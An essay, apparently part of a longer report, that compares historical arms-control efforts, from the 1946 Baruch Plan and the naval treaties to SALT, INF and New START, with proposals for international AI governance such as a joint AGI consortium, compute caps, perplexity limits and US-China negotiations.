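*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejects the obvious plan of a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to catch anyone who broke it. All five consultants say they started from this idea and gave it up, mainly because of rivalry between countries. Work on atomic power and work on atomic bombs are nearly the same for much of the way, so as long as each country did this work itself, its rivals would fear what it was for. The consultants concluded that no system of inspection could withstand this rivalry. If countries may run reactors for electricity, an inspector has to find out what the owner will do with the plutonium they produce, and a government can change its mind about that after the inspection.

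Inspection would also be an enormous job. A single plant of one type that enriches uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters, keeping track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, since nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. But Barnard and colleagues doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Worse, a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well, so the security dilemma would persist under a treaty.

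The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed banning countries from dangerous atomic activities, whatever the purpose. If only an international body may mine uranium, finding a national mine is a "red light", and nobody has to prove what the ore is for.

### From the mine to the reactor

The consultants called this body the Atomic Development Authority. Its geologists would survey the world for uranium and for thorium, a metal that can also yield bomb material once some uranium is available. It would own or lease the deposits, and mine and refine the ore. It would run the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium, including the existing American ones, and own everything they produced. Only its laboratories would be allowed to study atomic explosives, because without that research it would soon be unable to recognise new ways of making a bomb.

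Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually build power stations with fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would "denature" this fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would spoil it as an explosive but leave it usable in a reactor. Barnard and colleagues expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants and half from these safer ones. A country that diverted the fuel from one of the safer power stations might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

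The Authority would still carry out inspections, but often in the course of other work. An engineer who came to advise on a reactor would see what was in it. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to let the Authority's staff in.

Denaturing was the weakest part of the design. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse it with a large effort, and other scientists soon called it impractical. Zaidi and Dafoe say it does not work the way people then believed. Without it, many of the "safe" reactors would have been dangerous by the consultants' definition, and the Authority would have had to own far more of the industry.

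Any government could also send troops into the plants on its territory, and the Authority would have at most a token guard. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had much more than the others. If one country seized its share, the rest would know at once what it intended and could take over the plants on their own soil. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country might have a bomb 12 months after seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The plan could not make atomic weapons impossible, but if it broke down, the race would start again from roughly equal positions, with perhaps a year's notice.

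### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and rewrote parts of it. He kept the Authority, but left more of the mining and refining to private industry and added penalties. In the speech of 14 June 1946 known as *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a punishment in the Security Council, so Baruch wanted them to give up the veto in atomic matters.

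Baruch was also stricter about the order of events. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the whole system, including punishments, was working. Barnard and colleagues had left that date to be negotiated, although they too thought control of uranium had to come first. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as an opening step, with no equivalent American disclosure at that point.

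Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons. Within three months after it took effect, they would destroy all existing weapons, which only the United States had. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Under the Security Council, one committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure countries kept the agreement. The American embassy in Moscow, in a telegram to the State Department (1946), called the plan "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue, which was inspection.

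Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the Security Council veto over punishing violations, though the veto may not have mattered. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it without the Council's permission. The real sanction was war, and no voting rule would make a war against the Soviet Union easier. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, and then found it hard to compromise.

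### Who gives up what first

American officials had been arguing over the order of steps since November 1945, when Vannevar Bush proposed moving in stages, first sharing science, then setting up inspections, and finally giving up the bombs. The State Department then drafted a version in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that December. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. The table shows why both governments cared so much about the order.

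| Step | What happens | Risk for the United States | Risk for the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Americans explain enough science for others to judge the plan | A rival's five-year bomb project might become up to a year shorter | Small, as it has little to disclose yet |
| Uranium | The Authority surveys and takes over deposits | Others learn of its secret effort to buy up the world's ore | It reveals mines and sites that American bombers could attack, and the Americans can still walk away |
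| Plants | The Authority takes over American plants and builds others abroad | Rivals gain skills, and plants they could seize | It depends on an Authority that America's allies may dominate, while American bombs still exist |
| Bombs | The United States gives up its weapons | It loses its counterweight to the larger Soviet army, and a secret Soviet project may survive | The Americans still know how to build more |

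Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any time during the transition, the United States would still be ahead because it would still have its plants. The same assurance made the plan less attractive to Moscow. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to disclose both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Gromyko's proposed sequence had the reverse problem, since the Americans would have disarmed before they could check for a hidden Soviet project.

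Probably no schedule would have satisfied both sides. Because only the United States had atomic weapons, one side had to make the first irreversible sacrifice. Smaller steps would have made each sacrifice less frightening, but they would also have prolonged the period when the Soviet Union faced American bombs without any of its own.

### Why the plan failed

The UN commission voted on the American plan on 30 December 1946. Ten countries supported it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. Delegates reported a deadlock in May 1948 and suspended the discussions in November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

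Soviet policy was probably enough to defeat the plan. Stalin decided these questions personally, had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945, and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up the project. Some Soviet fears were still reasonable. A physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation wrote that the controlling body would "in reality, probably" be American, and the United States and its allies did dominate the United Nations at the time.

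Many American leaders did not want any version of the plan that the Soviet Union might accept. The army was shrinking, and the bomb seemed the cheapest way to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the country could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

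Secrecy made this reluctance worse. Truman believed Groves's forecast of a long monopoly, and secrecy rules kept Bush and other doubters from making their full case against it. Had Truman expected to lose the monopoly in three years, he would have had more reason to trade it away. In February 1946, the press reported that Soviet spies had been after atomic secrets, and support for sharing anything fell. In polls the previous September, about 70 per cent of Americans had already opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

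Scientists were the strongest lobby for international control and might have improved the plan, but they spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Oppenheimer later blamed American diplomacy as well as the Soviet government. He thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level, and dismissed the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026).

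Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plans had more than enough reasons to fail. In their view, clearer thinking and better-run talks would probably not have saved them. They can imagine success only in a very different world, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945, if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, or if leaders had been far more afraid of an arms race. Their conclusion seems right about Stalin, though they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side. American behaviour matters more to whether a less suspicious Soviet leader would have signed, which nobody can know.

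Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result, so they put less weight on the failure than on how people reasoned and reacted along the way. One attempt cannot show how often such plans fail, but this one shows that an extreme idea can move quickly. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the only nuclear power had made giving up its monopoly official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the feeling after a terrible war that ordinary politics had failed, and the prestige of the physicists. Support also came from unexpected people, such as Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who argued for a deal with the Soviet Union in cabinet just before he retired, when he had little to lose.

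### A joint project for AI

Several proposals would apply common ownership to AI. The closest to the plan of 1946 is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. As with the consultants' red light, any training run above a set size outside the consortium would be a violation, and nobody would have to judge what the model was for.

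Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, asks in Summerscales' article whether AI is now where the bomb was in September 1945. For negotiations, the early 1950s are a better match, because China already has strong models of its own. The 1946 negotiations were lopsided mainly because the United States had all the weapons and the Soviet Union had only information to offer, whereas today both sides would have something to give up.

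Ownership would be harder to arrange than in 1946. The consultants hoped to control uranium because they thought rich ore was scarce, but prospectors had found much more of it by the 1950s. Companies in many countries already own large numbers of AI chips. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering its limit, which would restrict more and more ordinary users. Safe work is also harder to separate from dangerous work. Leased reactor fuel was supposed to be useless for bombs, but a powerful model is itself dangerous when a company rents it out.

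The consultants' remedy for seizure does not apply to AI either. A government that seized an enrichment plant would still have had to build a bomb, which would have given the others time to react, whereas one that seized MAGIC's data centre could use the finished model the same day. Giving every member a copy would restore the balance but create more chances for theft or misuse. The engineers could encrypt the model so that it ran only when several governments supplied their keys, but whoever controlled the building would have plenty of time to look for a way round the encryption.

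CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a gentler model. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to build machines that none could easily afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Such a laboratory avoids most of the quarrels of 1946 because nobody has to surrender a weapon or submit to punishment, but it also does nothing to restrain a race. CERN never stopped anyone from building an accelerator, and the Soviet Union and its allies opened their own laboratory at Dubna two years later. Publishing everything would also be reckless if the results included the most capable AI models. CERN's approach suits research on AI safety better, since every developer can use a good method for testing or controlling a model. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed a joint safety project of this kind, and noted that it might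 draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems.

In 2025, the European Commission also compared its plan for large shared AI data centres to CERN. The plan is meant to help Europe catch up, so it would add a competitor.

Researchers at Forethought, a group in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI, have suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries set up this satellite consortium in 1964 under a provisional agreement, launched their first satellite the following April, and left the permanent terms for later. Votes depended on investment, and the United States began with about 61 per cent. For Americans, this model addresses much of what worried Baruch, because the leading country keeps control at first and needs no promise from its rivals, and members have a commercial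 reason to stay. Countries can also join before every detail is settled, whereas the negotiators of 1946 were trying to agree on a complete system. US control did decline under Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes.

The same arrangement is still open to the main Soviet objection of 1946, that the international body would really be American. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks did little harm, but two blocs racing to AGI could be nearly as dangerous as the many companies competing now. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two bitter rivals who can see each other's progress run almost the same risk as five less hostile ones. An American-led consortium would reduce the number of competitors, but it would make AI development much safer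 only if China did not become more afraid of losing the race.

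## Negotiated limits on numbers: battleships, missiles and warheads

The plans of 1946 would have taken the dangerous parts of atomic energy out of governments' hands. Most arms control has been less ambitious, letting each rival keep its weapons up to an agreed number. The rivals therefore need something they can count, such as battleships or missile silos, and the count has to closely reflect the threat they fear. Otherwise they can respect the limit and keep racing in some other way. This shift of competition from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free, called displacement, has troubled this kind of treaty for a century.

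### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan started a new battleship race that none of them could comfortably afford. Japan was spending almost a third of its government budget on the navy. The American building programme would have produced the world's strongest fleet by the mid-1920s, but Congress was losing interest in paying for it. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap nearly 1.9 million tons of capital ships (battleships and the faster but less armoured battle cruisers). Some were old, some were half-built and a few were only planned.

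The three countries signed a treaty in February 1922, together with France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five countries also agreed to a ten-year "building holiday", with a few exceptions. One exception let Britain build two new battleships to match the most modern American and Japanese ones.

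Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that the delegation had permission to give way. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet would then have to fight Japan thousands of miles from a good harbour, so Japan was in a stronger position than the 60 per cent figure alone would suggest.

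*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of why some limits on weapons last and others fail, identifies the wish to avoid a costly arms race as a primary motive for the treaty. The treaty met that aim for 14 years. Apart from Britain's two ships, the three leading navies started no battleships, and in 1930 they extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. But many Japanese officers had never accepted the ratio, and they gained influence as the military took over Japanese politics. Japan gave two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936. Britain laid down two battleships the next day. In November 1937 Japan began the Yamato, which weighed more than 60,000 tons.

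*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the think tank R Street, judges the treaty too harshly. It treats the treaty as a warning, arguing that it merely reorganised the competition to suit whichever country was willing to leave, because the others had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. But the American navy was weak in the early 1930s largely because Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaty allowed, and Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty size until 1934. Breakout, which means leaving an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond, was also hard with battleships, and an unlimited race suited Japan much less than the ratio its officers resented. The Yamato took four years to build, and in July 1940 Congress authorised another 1.3 million tons of warships, four times Japan's entire battleship allowance under the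 treaty.

### From battleships to cruisers

The treaty limited each cruiser, the next size of warship down, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. It did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Most cruisers of the time were smaller and carried 6-inch guns, but once the treaty set a maximum, admirals wanted ships that reached it.

By the end of 1928 Japan had laid down 12 of these heavy cruisers, Britain and Australia 15, and the United States 8. Congress approved 15 more in early 1929. A conference at Geneva in 1927 had failed to prevent this buildup because Britain wanted 70 cruisers of all sizes to protect its trade routes, while the United States preferred fewer and larger ships. The three countries did not agree on limits until 1930, in London, when they capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, and set totals for smaller cruisers, destroyers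 and submarines.

The shift to cruisers undid only part of what the treaty had achieved. Even at the full 10,000 tons each, the 35 heavy cruisers laid down by 1928 came to 350,000 tons, less than a fifth of the tonnage Hughes had offered to scrap. Cruisers were also much less powerful than battleships. The navies were still competing, but the competition cost less and had less at stake.

### SALT I and multiple warheads

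Displacement was a bigger problem in the nuclear race. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty capped defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning silos for long-range missiles (ICBMs) and tubes for missiles on submarines. The United States had 1,054 silos and could have up to 710 submarine tubes, while the Soviet Union had about 1,600 silos and could have up to 950 tubes.

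Negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. They put no limit on warheads, which satellites could not detect inside a missile. By then American engineers had developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The table gives approximate warhead counts, calculated from the number of missiles of each type and the number of warheads each type usually carried.

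| Force | Missiles before MIRVs | Separately aimed warheads | Missiles later | Separately aimed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs (late 1970s) | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,150 |
| American submarine missiles (late 1970s) | 656 | 656 | 656 | 5,100 |
| Soviet ICBMs (mid-1980s) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 6,400 |

Both countries stayed within the launcher limits, and the Soviet Union even reduced its number of ICBMs while quadrupling the warheads on them.

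MIRVs also made a surprise attack more tempting. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each silo it destroys, and so gains nothing. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 very large missiles with ten warheads each. These made up about a fifth of its ICBMs and carried enough warheads to aim nearly three at every American silo. By 1980 the number of launchers was no longer a fair measure of the danger, as it had been in 1965.

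SALT I did not cause all of this, because the United States had put its first MIRVs on missiles in 1970, two years before the agreement, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In the negotiations that year, each side proposed a ban on MIRVs. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviet Union was sure to refuse, and the Soviet proposal still allowed testing, so that the Soviet Union could catch up. Neither government tried hard to reach a compromise. The United States was several years ahead and did not want to lose its advantage, which lasted until the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would be like.

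### The INF and START treaties

The next agreements to take effect went further. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. That year START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, capped long-range warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them. SALT I, nineteen years earlier, had not limited warheads.

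| Treaty | In force | Limit for each side | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Launchers frozen at unequal levels | Warheads, bombers |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | The same missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Short-range weapons, warheads in storage |
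| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | Short-range weapons, warheads in storage |

These treaties cut the number of long-range warheads each country had ready for use from more than 10,000 in the late 1980s to an official count of 1,550 under New START. That count was slightly too low, because a bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry sixteen or more. Russia also developed a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, neither of which fitted the treaty's categories.

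The limits ended one at a time. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile. It also objected that the treaty did not bind China, which had built hundreds of missiles of the same range. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the main obstacles to keeping it going as the war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough now that China was expanding its own.

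The second obstacle, the presence of a third power, would remain even if the war ended. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers, but if three countries have equal numbers, each must worry that the other two will combine against it. An American government that wants enough warheads to deter Russia and China together will want more than either of them, and neither has any reason to accept that.

### Blinding lasers and the case for acting early

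Countries sometimes ban a weapon before they rely on it. By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one at arms fairs. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban. In October 1995 governments agreed on a protocol that forbids using lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, or selling or giving them to anyone. The United States cancelled its own laser rifle project that month. More than 100 countries have joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the clearest successes in arms control.

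One explanation is that a limit's success depends on how much armies want the weapon relative to how horrible people think it is, and on whether the limit is practical. Blinding lasers were an easy case on the first point, because armies can disable enemy soldiers in many other ways and almost everyone thought it cruel to blind people for life. The rule was also simple. It left armies free to use lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and dazzling people temporarily, so any effort that moved elsewhere went mostly into uses nobody had set out to prevent.

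MIRVs were just as new when the SALT talks began, and an early ban would have done far more good. No ban was agreed because the country that was ahead expected a large military benefit from them. Acting early helps when nobody yet has factories, careers or war plans that depend on a weapon, but it does little if the leader already knows that the weapon is valuable. Governments can therefore hope for early limits on AI mainly in narrow uses that they do not much want. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, never AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests applying the same principle to AI-accelerated biological threats, even without the conditions for a broad agreement. Chris McGuire, who led work on AI and China at the US National Security Council under President Biden, doubts that the nuclear promise will lead to much. McGuire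 argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that there is no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

### Whether only equals reach agreements

For several months in 2026, some Americans argued that the United States should increase its lead over China before negotiating over AI. Mahmood's *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026), a Pakistani newspaper column, attributes the idea to US policymakers, who reportedly want a lead of up to two years. Its subheading gives the historical reason, which is that past arms control "succeeded only between equals".

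McGuire, who now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, had made the argument in almost the same words on 24 September, in the Council's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. The longer lead comes from McGuire's earlier piece, published before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. It proposed closing the gaps in American export controls on AI chips, so that the lead would grow from eight months to "eighteen or twenty-four".

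McGuire argues that rivals have signed major arms treaties either when they were roughly equal overall or when one of them had decided that it could not win and had better accept a poor deal. SALT II in 1979, START I and New START set equal limits. McGuire counts SALT I as equal too, because the Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads. The INF Treaty is an example of the second situation, because Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford to keep racing. China still believes it can catch up, so McGuire thinks the United States must first convince it otherwise.

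The Washington Naval Treaty is a difficult case for this theory. The theory covers treaties between two countries and this one had five parties, but five governments should find it harder to agree than two. Its 5:5:3 ratio was also openly unequal. McGuire could reply that Japan fits the second situation, because Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, thought his country could never outbuild the United States. But the United States could probably have won the race, and it gave up that prospect to save money. Britain accepted equality after two centuries of naval supremacy. The theory explains why a weaker country might sign, but not why a stronger one would stop short of winning.

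"Parity" can also be defined loosely. If 1,600 launchers against 1,054 counts as equality because of differences elsewhere, then Japan's 60 per cent might count too, given the promise about Pacific bases. If every treaty fits the rule once someone finds an offsetting difference, the rule is little help to a negotiator working on the next one. McGuire's list also includes the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States then had more than five times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, which had certainly not given up the race. The treaty restrained both sides only mildly, because they could still test underground, but it was an agreement between unequal rivals.

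Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed a thousand more missiles than the United States, but both countries ended with none of the missiles it covered. The United States had been behind in this class of weapon, and in 1983 it began deploying new missiles in Europe to match the Soviet ones. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its own only after that, so part of its motive was that its rival was catching up.

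Unequal agreements have lasted about as long as equal ones. The unequal naval ratio and INF Treaty held for 14 and 31 years, while the equal limits of START I and New START lasted 15 years each. But inequality helped end the naval treaty. Japanese officers presented the ratio as a national insult, and their government demanded equality in 1934.

History supports McGuire's description of past treaties better than it supports the plan to widen the lead. In 1946 the United States had a four-year lead in atomic weapons, twice what McGuire hopes for in AI, and the Soviet Union responded by hurrying to catch up. McGuire also reports that Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A government that believes this will be reluctant to sign its own version of the INF Treaty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees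 that pressure is necessary but thinks China will never accept permanent second place. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that slows both countries.

Extending the American lead would also take time. Even if Chinese developers stopped work, the lead could grow by only one month each month, so extending it from eight months to eighteen would take ten months, and extending it to twenty-four would take sixteen. If China kept moving at half the American speed, this would take twenty to thirty-two months. McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months, so their capability would double at least twice, and perhaps eight times, before the negotiations meant to make them safe.

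McGuire's strongest reply is that the alternatives are worse, because letting China catch up would mean trusting a government with a poor record of keeping such promises, and waiting for an AI disaster to frighten both sides would be reckless. This is a reasonable case for export controls, but it does not show that a longer lead will produce an agreement. There is no known earlier race in which the leader deliberately widened the gap and then soon obtained a lasting treaty.

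### A cap on training compute

The quantity usually proposed for a numerical limit on AI is compute, the computing power used to train a model. Developers measure it in arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a safety law passed in 2025, already uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers have extra duties. In a hypothetical treaty, the United States and China might agree to train no model with more than that.

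The most obvious way for developers to keep advancing under a cap on computing power is to find better methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to put 179 old and new models on one scale of ability. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, with a score of 50 per cent when the two are equal. Using this scale, they estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, after *t* years, a fixed cap of 10^26 operations would allow abilities that once took 10^26 × 6^*t* operations.

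| Years after the agreement | What a cap of 10^26 allows, in operations at the original efficiency | Cap needed to hold ability where it started |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Over most of the 1970s, the United States used MIRVs to put about four times as many separately aimed warheads on the same number of missiles. If AI developers got six times as much out of a fixed amount of compute each year, they would reach a fourfold gain in about ten months.

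The rate could be lower under a real cap, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and some methods help only in very large training runs. A single scale of ability also hides differences between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. But the calculation would have to be badly wrong for a fixed cap to stay effective. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, developers could do four times as much with the same compute after two years.

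Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A cap at that level would not have restricted most of the company's releases this year. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, says the figure includes the later stages of training and worries about agreements that depend on monitoring only the largest data centres. If a smaller data centre is enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors under such an agreement would miss it. A commenter replying to that post noted that Anthropic said "most", so its strongest models may have used more.

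One remedy is to lower the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations, co-founder Sam McCandlish said in remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects this threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A tenfold reduction would offset about fifteen months of progress at the sixfold rate, and then someone would have to lower the threshold again.

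Another remedy is to limit something closer to ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Better methods lower perplexity just as more compute does, so a developer could not get around the limit by using compute more efficiently. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels that none will go below until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

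Developers who reached such a limit could still put their effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, as navies put theirs into cruisers. Perplexity, which Kaplan calls pretraining loss, does not depend on that stage. It is also awkward to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that developers usually measure perplexity per token, the fragment of text a model handles at one time, and that Anthropic cuts words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring per character would remove most of that difference.

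The speed of AI progress may be harder to deal with. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 on this scale. A developer would have taken eleven months to cross that band at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which would leave negotiators very little time to notice that they had set a limit in the wrong place.

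A government could instead cap all the compute that companies use for research, whatever the size of each training run. This would restrict the experiments that lead to better methods, so it would slow displacement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks the United States could adopt such a cap and keep its lead, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which it could maintain while slowing research. But a treaty that froze compute at nine to one would be far more unequal than the ratio Japan rejected.

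Some critics think numerical limits are the wrong approach to AI. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap (NIPP, 2026). They describe it as a general-purpose capability, for which countries compete by building up chips, factories, talent and energy. R Street likewise says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

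Navies had no common measure of tonnage before 1922 either. Each weighed its ships differently, so the negotiators invented "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel. Governments could similarly define a unit for AI. Setting a lasting limit would be harder, because the value of a computing operation changes every month, whereas a ton of battleship provided roughly the same fighting power in 1930 as in 1922. The naval powers needed eight years to extend their limits to cruisers, and the nuclear powers needed nineteen to cap warheads. An agreement on compute would therefore need either a built-in schedule for lowering the cap or someone with the authority to lower it without a new treaty.

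## Making a continuing race safer: mutual vulnerability and hotlines

Rivals that keep finding ways around agreed limits on weapon numbers can still make war between them less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to do this during the Cold War while they continued to build weapons. They gave up nearly all defence against each other's missiles, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war by striking first. They also set up direct lines of communication and rules of conduct to make an accident less likely to start a war.

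### Secure retaliation

Nuclear weapons deter a nuclear attack only if enough of them would survive it to strike back. Albert Wohlstetter popularized this point in 1959, when American bombers were based at a few airfields that a surprise attack might have destroyed. An enemy has a reason to destroy such bombers on the ground, and their owner has a reason to use them before that happens. The United States and the Soviet Union later put missiles in concrete silos and on submarines, which an enemy cannot reliably find.

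When both sides can retaliate like this, they are in mutual vulnerability, which means each can do unacceptable harm to the other even if the other strikes first. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, called the American ability to do this "assured destruction". By the end of his term, he defined it as the ability to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing an attack. Donald Brennan, a strategist who wanted missile defences, popularised the name "mutual assured destruction" because its initials spell "MAD".

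*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. The strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage *D*, and the attacker loses *I* by launching either way. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Silos and submarines make a first strike less attractive by keeping π low. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if *V* is more than about 122, but with a 10 per cent chance *V* must be more than 9,100.

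### Why missile defence could make both sides less safe

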